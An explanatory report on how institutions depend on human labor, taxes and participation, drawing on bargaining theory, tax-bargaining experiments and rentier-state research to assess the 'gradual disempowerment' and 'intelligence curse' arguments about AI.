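# How States, Firms and Culture Depend on Human Participation, and How Automation Could Weaken That Dependence

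## What it means for an institution to depend on people

States, firms and cultures depend on contributions from ordinary people. People pay taxes, staff offices and armies, work for wages, buy what firms sell, and create and repeat the songs, stories and beliefs that make up a culture. This dependence gives them some influence over how institutions behave. Machines already supply some of these contributions, and advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could let them supply many more. Researchers disagree about how much influence people would then lose, and about whether votes, laws and property could protect people whom no institution needs.

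An institution depends on a group to the extent that it would lose something it values if the group stopped contributing and nothing could replace the contribution. For example, a government that raises most of its money from taxes on wages depends on wage earners, because if they stopped working or hid what they earned, it would lose money that it could not soon raise elsewhere. This dependence gives wage earners bargaining power, the ability to obtain better terms because the other side would lose by going without them. Some of their influence is explicit, meaning that they exert it on purpose, by voting, striking or withholding payment. The rest is implicit, in that a finance ministry that wants revenue next year has a reason to favor a healthy, literate and employed population even if no one asks it to.

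This report uses four terms from economics. Automation is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines. Capital is the stock of machines, buildings, software and other assets that firms use in production. Rent is income from controlling something scarce, such as an oil field, beyond what is needed to keep it in use. The labor share is the fraction of an economy's income that goes to people for their work, while the rest goes to owners of capital. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labor share at around 60% for over a century. The share has still varied during that time. *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (Leduc and Liu, 2019) reported a substantial fall over the previous twenty years and attributed much of it to automation.

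### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed the equation Pab = Dba, meaning that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. He defined A's power as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. B's dependence rises the more B cares about goals that A controls, and falls the more easily B can reach those goals some other way. Emerson did not specify exactly how dependence varies with these two factors.

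On this account, a person or group has power over somebody in particular, and may be weak toward somebody else. Power is also a potential that shows only when A demands something B would rather not do, so one side may have a great deal of power even if it never makes such a demand. When an employer and a workforce depend heavily on each other, their power over each other does not cancel out, and each can get a lot from the other.

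Emerson's illustration concerns two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns. Then a third child, C, moves into the neighborhood and befriends A but not B. Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate. B is as good a playmate as before, but A now has a substitute. A machine that can do a worker's job puts the employer in A's position.

Emerson expected lopsided relations to be unstable and listed four ways they could even out. The weaker party can want less, find other sources of what it wants, make the stronger party value the relationship more (by conferring status, for instance), or cut off the stronger party's alternatives. The last usually takes a coalition, and Emerson's example was organized labor. A union that covers every worker can keep an employer from replacing its members with other workers, but not with machines, unless its members also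 run the machines or can obtain a law against using them. Emerson drew mainly on research on small groups, and the support he reported came from two experiments, so applying the theory to whole states and economies requires separate evidence.

### A bargaining formula

Emerson's equation gives the direction of an effect and no amounts. For amounts, economists use bargaining models. Let Y be what an institution and a group of people produce together, Y0 what the institution gets without the people, and u what the people get on their own. The surplus, or gain from cooperating, is Y − Y0 − u. If b is the people's share of the surplus, they receive

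u + b(Y − Y0 − u).

Suppose Y = 100, Y0 = 20, u = 10 and b = 1/2. The surplus is 70, and the people receive 10 plus half of 70, or 45. If a machine then lets the institution produce 80 without them, the surplus falls to 10 and they receive 15, even though they work as well as before and total output is the same. If the economy then doubles, so that Y = 200, but better machines raise Y0 to 180, the surplus is still 10 and the people still receive only 15 of the 200.

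| Case | Y | Y0 | Surplus | People receive | Their part of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 100 | 20 | 70 | 45 | 45% |
| After the machine | 100 | 80 | 10 | 15 | 15% |
| Growth with better machines | 200 | 180 | 10 | 15 | 7.5% |
| Growth that still needs people | 200 | 110 | 80 | 50 | 25% |

Growth alone therefore does not restore the claim. With u and b fixed, the payment depends on the gap between Y and Y0, which is what the people add. Growth does help in the last row, because the gap widens from 80 to 90. Much of the argument over automation is about whether Y or Y0 will grow faster. If Y0 + u reaches Y, there is nothing left to bargain over and the people have only u.

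The formula is a version of Nash bargaining, which labor economists use widely, but it has failed at least one direct test. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) studied four Austrian reforms that raised unemployment benefits, and therefore u, for some workers but not others. The standard model predicted that wages would rise by 24 to 48 cents for each extra dollar of benefit. They rose by less than one cent, and the main estimates rule out a rise of more than three. The reforms did not change Y0, the quantity that automation changes, so they did not test that half of the formula. The same study put b at about 0.1, based on research into how much of a firm's gains reach its workers' pay. With b at 0.1, the people in the example would receive 17 before the machine and 11 after it, a much smaller loss because they were getting little of the surplus to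 begin with.

In a rival account of bargaining, a fallback matters only when it beats the deal already on the table. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, describes a seller and a buyer who would settle on £60,000 for a house. An outside offer of £59,000 does not help the seller, because she could not credibly threaten to take it, but the buyer has to match an offer above £60,000. This principle might also explain why Austrian wages did not respond to the higher benefits. In our example, with an even split as the starting point, the people get 50 at first, because the institution already receives 50 and its fallback of 20 is no threat. They get 20 once the machine raises that fallback to 80, and 20 again in the doubled economy. These amounts are close to the formula's, but pay follows a different path. Machines could improve the institution's fallback from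 20 to 50 without affecting anyone's pay, and every improvement after that would reduce pay by the same amount. A long period in which automation seems harmless would then be weak evidence about what comes next.

A substitute for workers can weaken their bargaining position even if the institution never uses it. *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (Leduc and Liu, 2023) models a firm that can automate an unfilled job if the cost turns out low enough. That option makes the vacancy more valuable to the firm and weakens the worker's position in wage negotiations. In two decades of American industry data, cheaper computing equipment was associated with larger falls in real wages in the industries more open to automation, while vacancies rose and unemployment fell. This is a correlation, and computer prices are a rough proxy for the cost of automating, though the result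 held after controlling for unionization and offshoring. If Leduc and Liu are right, workers can lose bargaining power while keeping their jobs, and the loss will not show up in employment figures.

### When dependence gives people influence

An institution's dependence on people gives them influence when their contribution matters to the institution, no cheap substitute exists, and they can withhold the contribution together. The first two conditions are Emerson's two sources of dependence. The third determines whether people can use the power that dependence gives them. For example, a plantation depended almost entirely on enslaved workers, but its owner used force to stop them from withholding their labor.

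Substitutes can be temporary. Muthoo gives the example of Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before the government confronted the miners' union. The stockpile only had to last longer than the miners could hold out. A strike fund helps a union in the same way, by letting its members go longer without pay.

A single person's refusal rarely matters, because the institution can rely on everyone else to cover for them. Suppose ten workers together account for the 80 units in the first case above. If one walks out, the other nine cover most of her work and output falls only from 100 to 98. With a fallback of 1, she can bargain for 1.5. Ten workers who bargain separately thus receive 15 in total, against 45 if they bargain as a group. In this example, they lose exactly as much by bargaining separately as they did to the machine. People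 who refuse can also be fined or lose their jobs, while any concession they win benefits those who didn't refuse as well. Each person therefore has a reason to wait for the others.

However, a few people in the right position can have more power than thousands elsewhere. In *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, Wright (2000) distinguishes the structural power workers have because of their position in the economy from the associational power they gain by forming unions and parties. Workers have structural power, for instance, when labor is scarce or when they hold a strategic place in a key industry. Their jobs need not be prestigious. An interview in Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, gives the example of maids and nannies. If they stop coming to work, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may not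 get to work either.

People can exert implicit influence without organizing. A hungry or badly schooled workforce produces less, and the loss comes all at once, as if the workers had agreed to it. Even a ruler who has banned unions and elections has some reason to prevent that loss. But this reason is only as strong as the ruler's need for the work, and it covers only what keeps people productive. It doesn't protect people who cannot work or freedoms that don't affect output.

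### The gradual disempowerment thesis

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that as AI replaces people, they lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, without any sudden seizure of power. Kulveit and colleagues set it out in six claims.

1. People take part in large systems such as economies and governments, and these systems broadly deliver what people want, although nothing in their nature guarantees it.
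2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate acts such as voting and consumer choice, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
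5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse. Money buys policy, for instance, and policy brings in more money.
6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems together, people will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly even to keep themselves alive, and that would be an existential catastrophe.

The third claim is the bargaining example on a large scale, with Y0 rising everywhere. The fourth could hold even if institutions went on needing people as much as ever. The second is the hardest to check because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede, nobody has seen a society without implicit influence. The evidence has to come from partial cases, such as states that depend on oil income. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine modeled their "intelligence curse" on these states, claiming that states and firms that depend on AI income will lose the incentive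 to invest in people.

The outcome could be mild or severe. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth, or even grow richer through capital ownership or government payments, but have less part in economic decisions. The economy grows, but a growing share of its activity serves purposes that people did not choose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because firms stop making goods that only people want. In the formula, this difference appears in u. In the move from 45 out of 100 to 15 out of 200, u stays fixed at 10. If machines drive up the price of land and food, u falls too, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

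Kulveit and colleagues extend both ideas beyond the economy. Citizens might keep voting in a safe and efficient state whose main decisions no longer depend on them, or they might face laws they cannot understand and a government that does not need them.

The sixth claim requires more than the first five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that dependence on machines, or a temporary handover of decisions, becomes permanent disempowerment only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. Someone could accept that automation weakens bargaining power and still expect voters, courts or owners to reverse the damage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the gradual scenarios themselves. The following sections test the claims against the evidence, one dependence at a time, starting with dependence on taxpayers.

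## How taxing people gives them a claim on the state

Tax bargaining is an exchange in which a government offers taxpayers services, policies or a say in decisions, and they pay more readily in return. It starts when a ruler needs money, often for a war, and cannot raise enough from his own property. People who have wealth can hide it, move it out of his reach or stop producing it. He can send collectors and soldiers to take it, but they cost money, and harsh collection leads people to hide more of it. He may end up with more money if he offers something that makes people more willing to pay, such as a road, a court that protects their property or an assembly that must approve new taxes. In the bargaining formula above, Y0 is what he can collect by force alone and Y is what he can collect when people cooperate. The larger the gap between them, the more he can concede and still gain.

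In *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance*, Moore calls the general version of this idea the fiscal contract proposition, which holds that states depending on broad taxes tend toward accountable, representative government. This is at most a tendency, and Moore warns that governments may instead tax by coercion, which damages their relations with citizens and makes bad government worse. Moore adds that officials in poor countries have some incentive to tax this way.

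### Taxes and the rise of parliaments

In early modern Europe, wars became too expensive for rulers to fund by older means such as collecting rent on their own land and selling public offices, so they turned to taxing their subjects at large. Weigel (2020) recounts in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* that the economist Joseph Schumpeter and the sociologist Charles Tilly both thought these taxes provoked new demands for public services and representation. In Tilly's account, rulers made concessions where ordinary people resisted hard.

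Douglass North and Barry Weingast applied the idea to England's revolution of 1688. Before the revolution, taxpayers refused to pay what the king demanded, and the Crown had repeated fiscal crises. Afterward, Parliament supplied enough revenue in exchange for more power over the Crown. North and Weingast stressed that a king's promise is worth little if he can break it once he has the money. People can hold him to it through a parliament that controls next year's taxes.

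The political scientist Margaret Levi called tax payment "quasi-voluntary" when people choose to pay but the state punishes those it catches not paying. In her account, people go on paying as long as they trust the government to keep its side of the bargain and believe that most others are paying too. Levi also thought that English monarchs conceded more than French monarchs because the English monarchs were in a weaker bargaining position.

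### Who gets the concessions

Bates and Lien (1985) argued in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government* that governments seeking revenue may defer to the policy preferences of the people they tax, and that people with more mobile assets may get a better bargain. The formula and figures below are a simplified illustration of this argument, not Bates and Lien's own model.

Suppose a group owns taxable wealth B and the ruler taxes it at rate t. He can also offer the group a concession worth v, measured as a fraction of its wealth, so that its net burden is t − v. Let e stand for how easily the wealth escapes: for each percentage point of net burden, e percent of it moves abroad, goes into hiding or is no longer produced. The ruler collects

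R = tB(1 − e(t − v)),

and the concession adds tBev to his revenue. Now take landowners and merchants who each own 100 and pay 20%. Land is hard to move, so e is 0.5 for the landowners and 2 for the merchants. The ruler considers a concession worth 10% of each group's wealth.

| Group | e | Revenue without concession | Revenue with concession | Gain to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landowners | 0.5 | 18 | 19 | 1 |
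| Merchants | 2 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

If the concession costs the ruler 2, he will grant it to the merchants and refuse it to the landowners, even though the landowners pay more tax. If e were zero, a concession would raise no extra revenue, however badly he needed the money. In this example, paying heavy taxes gives people influence only if they can also pay less. The gap between the groups depends on their paying the same rate. A ruler who could raise the rate on land alone would have more to gain from placating landowners, though they would then be paying far more.

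Tax bargaining therefore favors people whose wealth can escape taxation, and they may be a small part of the population. Bates and Lien thought their analysis explained the limits of democracy as well as its origins, because it shows how particular parts of the private sector can gain control over policy. A modern employee can hardly hide her pay if her employer reports it to the tax office. She can work less or emigrate, but most of her influence over taxes has to come from her vote or her union. If automation shifts income from wages to capital, this kind of bargaining power will also shift from workers to owners of capital.

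### Whether coercion came first

The usual history may reverse cause and effect. Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, argues that representation began as a duty to the king and only later became a right. On this account, English kings could already tax heavily before Parliament existed, and Parliament worked because they were strong. Kings ordered nobles to attend because the nobles held their land from the Crown. During the thirteenth century they also began ordering towns and counties to send representatives, who had to have full power to bind their communities so that nobody at home could later reject a tax. The communities paid their representatives' costs, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service.

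Rebel barons forced Magna Carta on King John in 1215 after almost two decades of extortionate taxation, which a weak king could not have imposed. The charter is a standard example of rights traded for taxes, but only two of its 63 articles concerned taxes, and later reissues left both out. By 1400, Parliament had responded to kings' demands for taxes forty times by asking them to reconfirm the charter. Parliament kept granting the money even though the kings kept breaking their promises. In France, local groups were independent enough to bargain hard and resisted the king's demands, and representation never became the basis of government across the country.

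The American case has a similar problem. Ross (2004), in *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?*, cites the war for independence, which began as a rebellion against British taxes, as one reason to think taxation led to representation in the past. Boucoyannis replies that the colonists' demand produced a revolution rather than a bargain, and that American representative practices grew out of existing colonial institutions.

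She argues that what mattered was whether a king could tax the most powerful people in the country. English nobles paid taxes, so they had a reason to support, and fight over, the institution that set them. Where nobles escaped taxation, the towns were too weak to resist the ruler alone, and parliaments declined. This counts against the idea that mobile wealth was decisive. Medieval merchants could move their assets (a high e in the formula), but they were neither the richest group nor the one best able to resist a king (a low B).

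Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining may explain how rights survived and spread once a parliament existed. Her later book, *Kings as Judges* (2021), gives more weight to the courts and other institutions within which rulers and subjects bargained. Taxation still matters in her account, which suggests that a parliament would be in danger if the people most able to restrain the government no longer had to pay taxes, even if everyone else still did.

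### Whether people demand more when the state taxes them

Kings did not choose at random whom to tax, so it is hard to separate the effects of taxation from those of war or wealth. An experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo avoided this problem. In 2015 the province of Kasaï Central lost a diamond-rich territory when the country redrew its internal borders, and its revenue fell by about 40%. The governor turned to a property tax that the government had only ever tried to enforce on a few commercial buildings. Weigel worked with the government to randomize the tax campaign across 431 neighborhoods of Kananga, a city of about a million people.

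From April to December 2016, collectors went door to door in 253 of the neighborhoods. They registered each property, wrote a tax number on the wall and asked for payment. Most owners owed about $2, roughly the median household's daily income. In the other 178 neighborhoods, owners were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves to pay. Violence later kept the survey team out of one district, and a few neighborhoods contained no homes, so the final comparison covers 356 neighborhoods. Where collectors visited, 11.6% of owners paid, compared with 0.1% elsewhere.

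Weigel then measured whether people would go to some trouble to be heard. He could not use voting because the authorities had canceled elections, so he recorded who attended town hall meetings with provincial officials and who delivered an anonymous evaluation of the government to a box downtown. In untaxed neighborhoods, about 16% of the people surveyed did at least one of these things. The campaign raised the figure by 5 percentage points, or 31%. Participating cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. On average, eight months had passed since the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

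Several things could explain this. People who have paid may feel entitled to something in return. A visit from tax collectors may persuade people that the government is now capable enough to be worth influencing. Or people may realize that they can use their future payments to bargain.

Weigel found no difference in participation between people who paid and people who did not, which counts against a sense of entitlement as the reason. But in the taxed neighborhoods, registered households were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than households that the collectors had missed. This pattern fits bargaining better, since a person who has already paid can no longer threaten to withhold that payment. So do the remarks people made at the meetings. About a third explicitly linked taxes to better government. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked,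 "so why should we pay?"

The evidence for bargaining is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. Weigel randomized the campaign by neighborhood, but not which households within a neighborhood registered or paid, and his attempts to correct for this gave imprecise estimates. He points out that 86% of participants in taxed neighborhoods had not paid. But about 88% of all owners there had not paid either, so nonpayers were not noticeably more likely to participate than payers. Weigel acknowledges that they should have been if bargaining were the only mechanism.

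The evidence for the government capacity explanation is also mixed. People in taxed neighborhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue and knew more about taxpayers, which might have made it seem worth influencing. But households that collectors visited several times did not participate more, and neither did people who lived next to a taxed neighborhood. Weigel had preferred the capacity explanation in an earlier paper on the same experiment, *No participation without taxation?*, and the fact that he changed his mind is a reason to trust the 5-point increase more than any one explanation of it.

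Other experiments found that people care just as much about public money that did not come from taxes. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues, in *Taxation without Representation?*, gave large representative samples of people in Ghana and Uganda the chance to sign petitions and donate money for closer scrutiny of government spending. About half did so, and participants were no more willing to act over tax revenue than over revenue from oil or foreign aid. A later version of the study, *Oil and aid revenue produce equal demands for accountability as taxes*, suggests two possible reasons: value-added tax is easy to overlook because sellers include it in their prices, and people may feel strongly that all public revenue belongs to them.

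The first reason could reconcile these results with those from Kananga, where a collector came to the door and asked for cash. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that less visible taxes may provoke much less public pressure than direct ones, and notes that indirect taxes now bring in most of the world's tax revenue. A government can depend heavily on people who hardly notice they are paying. They keep their implicit influence, but may be less likely to demand anything.

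### Whether governments deliver more for taxes

The Kananga experiment measured what people asked for but not whether they got it. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez, 2016) examines public services in Colombian municipalities, which collect property taxes and also receive royalties from oil extracted in their territory.

A town that collects more tax may be better run to begin with, so Martínez looked for changes in revenue that towns could do little to control. Tax revenue rises sharply when a national agency reassesses a town's properties, which it does periodically. The timing depends mainly on how many reassessments the agency can carry out. Oil royalties are a fixed share of the value of the oil at world prices, and Colombia produces too little oil to affect those prices. He could therefore compare how services changed when each kind of revenue rose between 2005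 and 2011.

Additional property tax revenue increased school enrollment, improved water quality and made it more likely that all of a town's poor residents had subsidized health insurance. These effects were at least ten times as large as those of an equal increase in royalties, which had almost no effect on these outcomes or on infant mortality. Yet towns had to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met set targets, while they could spend most of their property tax revenue on other things. Higher royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and senior officials, find them guilty and remove them from office.

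Martínez checked some other explanations for the gap. Tax revenue improved services in oil towns too, which suggests that worse government there was not the reason. Differences in how readily towns spent the two kinds of money could not account for the gap either, as they might have if officials were saving a temporary windfall. Services in oil towns had still not improved after seven years, which is evidence against the idea that the oil money had gone into projects that take years to finish.

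He is less certain why tax revenue worked better than royalties. Taxpayers may know more about how much money the town has, or care more about how it is spent. Protests over local services became more likely when tax revenue rose and less likely when royalties did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Mayors could not run for re-election, so fear of losing the next election cannot be the whole reason. The extra revenue did not come from a deal either, since a reassessment raised people's tax bills whether they agreed or not, so taxing people may improve government even without bargaining.

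Local taxes supplied only about 13% of the average Colombian municipality's revenue, and most of the rest came from central government transfers. This suggests that a government may spend tax money better than oil money even when most of its revenue comes from sources other than its taxpayers. However, a country that gets most of its revenue from oil could still behave quite differently from a Colombian town.

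## What happens to states that live on oil instead of taxes

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Libya have all at times drawn more than half of their public revenue from oil. Political scientists call such countries rentier states because they are funded mainly by rents, in this case oil income, rather than by taxes on their populations. Their governments depend less on taxpayers than any others do, so they are the nearest thing to a test of what happens when that dependence disappears.

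*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) traces the modern use of the term "rentier state" to Hussein Mahdavy, who in 1970 applied it to states that receive large rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Hazem Beblawi, who edited a 1987 book on the subject with Giacomo Luciani, added that the money must go straight to the state and that only a few people help generate it, while most only distribute or spend it. A country that exports coffee would not qualify, because growing coffee takes many workers and private sellers receive the money first.

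### Three ways oil could weaken accountability

Luciani emphasized the role of low taxes. A government with enough oil money can tax people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little may demand little in return. The earlier example of tax bargaining shows how this could work. A ruler who taxed merchants at 20% gained 4 from a concession that cost him 2. If oil lets him cut the rate to 5%, the same concession brings in only 1, so he will refuse it. But a ruler who only wanted as much money as possible would keep the 20% tax and take the oil income too. The theory therefore holds only if he has some other reason to tax less, such as wanting to avoid the demands that come with taxes.

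Governments can also use oil money to buy loyalty through public jobs, subsidies and favors. Scholars have argued that the Mexican oil boom of the 1970s propped up one-party rule in this way, and that Saudi spending programs reduced pressure for democracy. A government that pays for so much may also leave little room for independent business groups, unions or charities, which might otherwise organize opposition.

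Finally, a ruler can spend oil money on soldiers and police. In the Republic of Congo, an oil boom in the 1990s helped the government build up its army and train a special presidential guard. Iran's monarchy also spent heavily on its military, but a revolution overthrew it in 1979.

The Middle East specialist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, doubted the first step of the argument. He saw little evidence that taxes in the region had ever led people to demand an account of how rulers spent them. Harsh taxation caused revolts there, but not pressure for democracy. A field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia supports the theory. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that a "taxation" treatment made villagers monitor officials more closely and a "windfall" treatment did not. That result conflicts with the experiments in Ghana and Uganda, where people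 cared as much about oil money as about taxes.

### How people in oil states live

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine write that rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil instead of taxes, occasionally build large safety nets but in many cases leave nearly everyone in abject poverty. They quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of two such states, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource rents of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s, when both were desperately poor. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

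Oman is one of several exceptions. Eibl and Hertog's account of why rulers build welfare states covers most of the Gulf monarchies. Ross has little doubt that countries with extreme oil wealth, such as Saudi Arabia, are far richer than they would be without it, but he is less sure about countries with moderate oil wealth, such as Nigeria.

The Democratic Republic of Congo, Drago and Laine's main example of poverty, is a weak example of a state that can ignore its people because it is rich. In 2024, 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day despite some $24 trillion in untapped minerals, but the government earns nothing from minerals still in the ground. By Drago and Laine's own figure, mining supplies about a third of the state's revenue. The country has also been through long wars, which may help explain its poverty.

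Eibl and Hertog would expect most oil rulers to keep the money for a small elite, since welfare brings them little economic return. They argue that rulers share it when they face a credible threat of revolt. Oman's sultan did not need his people's taxes, but he needed them not to rebel, so they had some influence. Welfare granted under this threat can be generous, but people have no vote with which to defend it if the threat fades.

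### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

Ross (2001) made the first careful statistical test of the claim that oil hinders democracy. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, he tested whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, predicted its score on a 0–10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's earlier democracy score. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than the model would otherwise predict. The effect shrank but remained when he accounted for the Arabian Peninsula separately, so it was not due to the Gulf monarchies alone.

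Ross also looked for evidence of the three routes. When he added a measure of taxation to the model, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These measures are rough, and they leave most of the effect unexplained.

A larger problem is that oil states may differ from other states in ways the controls miss. The standard remedy is to give each country its own constant, called a fixed effect, so that the model compares the country with itself at other times. Ross mentioned in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant when he did this.

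Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, used data going back to 1800 to look for a long-run relationship within countries between reliance on resources and type of government. They analyzed countries both individually and in groups. Increases in reliance were not associated with more authoritarian rule, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

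Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that most of those two centuries were no test of the theory. No country produced even $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the oil rents in developing countries. Then governments nationalized the industry or forced better contracts, and by one estimate their share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it should have started to do so around then.

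They tested this by adding one term to Haber and Menaldo's model. In simplified form, the new model is

D = a + g + b × Oil + c × Oil × After,

where D is a country's democracy score, a is its fixed effect, g is a constant for each year that captures worldwide trends, and After equals 1 in the years after 1980 and 0 before. The effect of oil is b in the early period and b + c in the later one. Haber and Menaldo's version had no c, so it forced the effect to be the same in 1850 and 2000. With the same data, Andersen and Ross found that c was negative. The overall effect after the break, b + c, was also negative and statistically significant when they placed the break in 1982 or later.

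Simple counts show the same pattern. Between 1940 and 1980, autocracies with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, autocracies without oil became democracies more than twice as often as those with it. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo took this as evidence against an oil curse, but other states had democratized faster.

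The size of the effect is less certain. In one version of the model, an increase of about $2,600 in oil income per person lowered the democracy score by 1 point out of 100 after five years if the break came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Andersen and Ross say they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change. Something else about oil states might have kept them out of the wave of democratization in the 1980s and 1990s. It would have to have mattered much less before then, because fixed effects already account for whatever stayed the same.

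Later research has not settled the matter. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined the results of 29 studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy that varied considerably by region. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect, even after 1980. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil helped determine which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became sovereign countries. If oil-rich monarchies survived as states while similar monarchies without oil were absorbed by larger neighbors, oil and autocracy will be correlated among today's countries even if oil never helped a ruler withstand domestic opposition. After correcting for this, they found that oil had a negligible effect on the survival of autocracies. Pooling more studies of the same countries would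 not remove this bias.

Studying countries where oil production has declined avoids part of this problem. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell, and protests for democracy became more common. The rise was about 13 points in countries where production peaked after 1980, as the theory predicts. But those countries had only stopped falling behind countries without oil. Baehr examined oil exporters that lost revenue because of the American shale boom and found targeted reforms rather than broad political liberalization. A fall in oil income may therefore have to be long and deep before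 it changes who holds power.

Schmoll and Swenson's *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* concludes that researchers still disagree about whether there is a curse, but that there is substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. This seems fair for the period since the 1970s, although Waldner and Smith's objection makes it less certain than the number of supporting studies suggests. The evidence that oil destroys democracies is much weaker. Ross's 2015 review found mixed results, and Caselli and Tesei's *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes and Political Stability* found that windfalls had no effect on the political system in democracies but made some autocracies more autocratic.

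### Norway and the timing of oil

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped. When companies found oil there in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and already had a capable bureaucracy, little corruption, working courts and a critical press. Steinar Holden, a Norwegian economist whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that countries without such a history could copy it. Norway put its oil money into a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. In Equatorial Guinea, oil money went to a dictator whose state barely existed outside the security services.

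The two countries differed in too many other ways for the contrast to show that timing was decisive. Oman also had an autocrat and few modern institutions when the oil money came, yet its people's health improved very quickly. Good institutions before oil were evidently not necessary for living standards to rise. They may matter more for whether people can control their government, as Norwegians can and Omanis cannot.

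Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested timing more systematically in 12 countries. From the year each country's oil discoveries peaked, they compared it with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted average of countries that had no such peak but had similar democracy scores and economies beforehand. Cameroon, for instance, scored −4 for democracy about 25 years after its peak, on a scale from −10 to 10, while its twin scored about 5. Sudan and the Republic of Congo also ended up well below their twins. India and Colombia, the only two of the 12 that were highly democratic beforehand, showed no significant effect.

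Drago and Laine cite this study as finding that most states became less democratic after discovering oil. But in several cases the gap opened because the twin became more democratic. Vietnam's score stayed at −7 while its twin's rose to about 6. The study is also weak evidence that democracy protects a country, since it has only two relevant cases and Norway was not in the sample. Colombia ended up about 2 points below its twin, though a gap that size could have arisen by chance.

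Other cases give the timing argument mixed support. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that the United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, which fits the argument. But they add that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, where it had arrived under a dictatorship. In Brazil, the rules for sharing offshore royalties gave some towns far more than others almost at random. Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026), in *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, found that the money helped incumbents win re-election only where local institutions were weak. This is better evidence that institutions matter than any comparison of Norway with a dictatorship, but the mayors in the study still had to face voters.

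Norway may also have been protected simply because its government still had to raise most of its money from sources other than oil. Drago and Laine list Norway among states that get most of their earnings from resources, but they put oil at about 30% of its public revenue, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia. Norway's history is therefore weak evidence of what a democracy would do if it hardly needed taxpayers.

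### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI will put states and companies in the position of an oil ruler. Their argument has six premises.

1. Powerful institutions invest in ordinary people because people bring them taxes or profits, or because people can affect whether they keep power.
2. AI and robots will do almost all work better and more cheaply than people can.
3. A few companies and states will control the income, because AI takes enormous amounts of capital to build and run.
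4. States will then live on taxes from AI companies and their suppliers, while companies will earn their money from AI systems and not from employees.
5. Money spent on schools, wages or welfare will therefore bring no economic return, and a state that spends it anyway may fall behind its rivals.
6. People will also lose the power to threaten their rulers, because governments will have far better surveillance and autonomous weapons.

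"The Intelligence Curse" concludes that states and companies will, by default, stop investing in people, who will then be unable to support themselves. It suggests watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich industrial country in 2022, and a rise toward the shares that Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil would be a sign that the curse was taking hold. But Norway is a well-run democracy, and it would already count as cursed by this standard.

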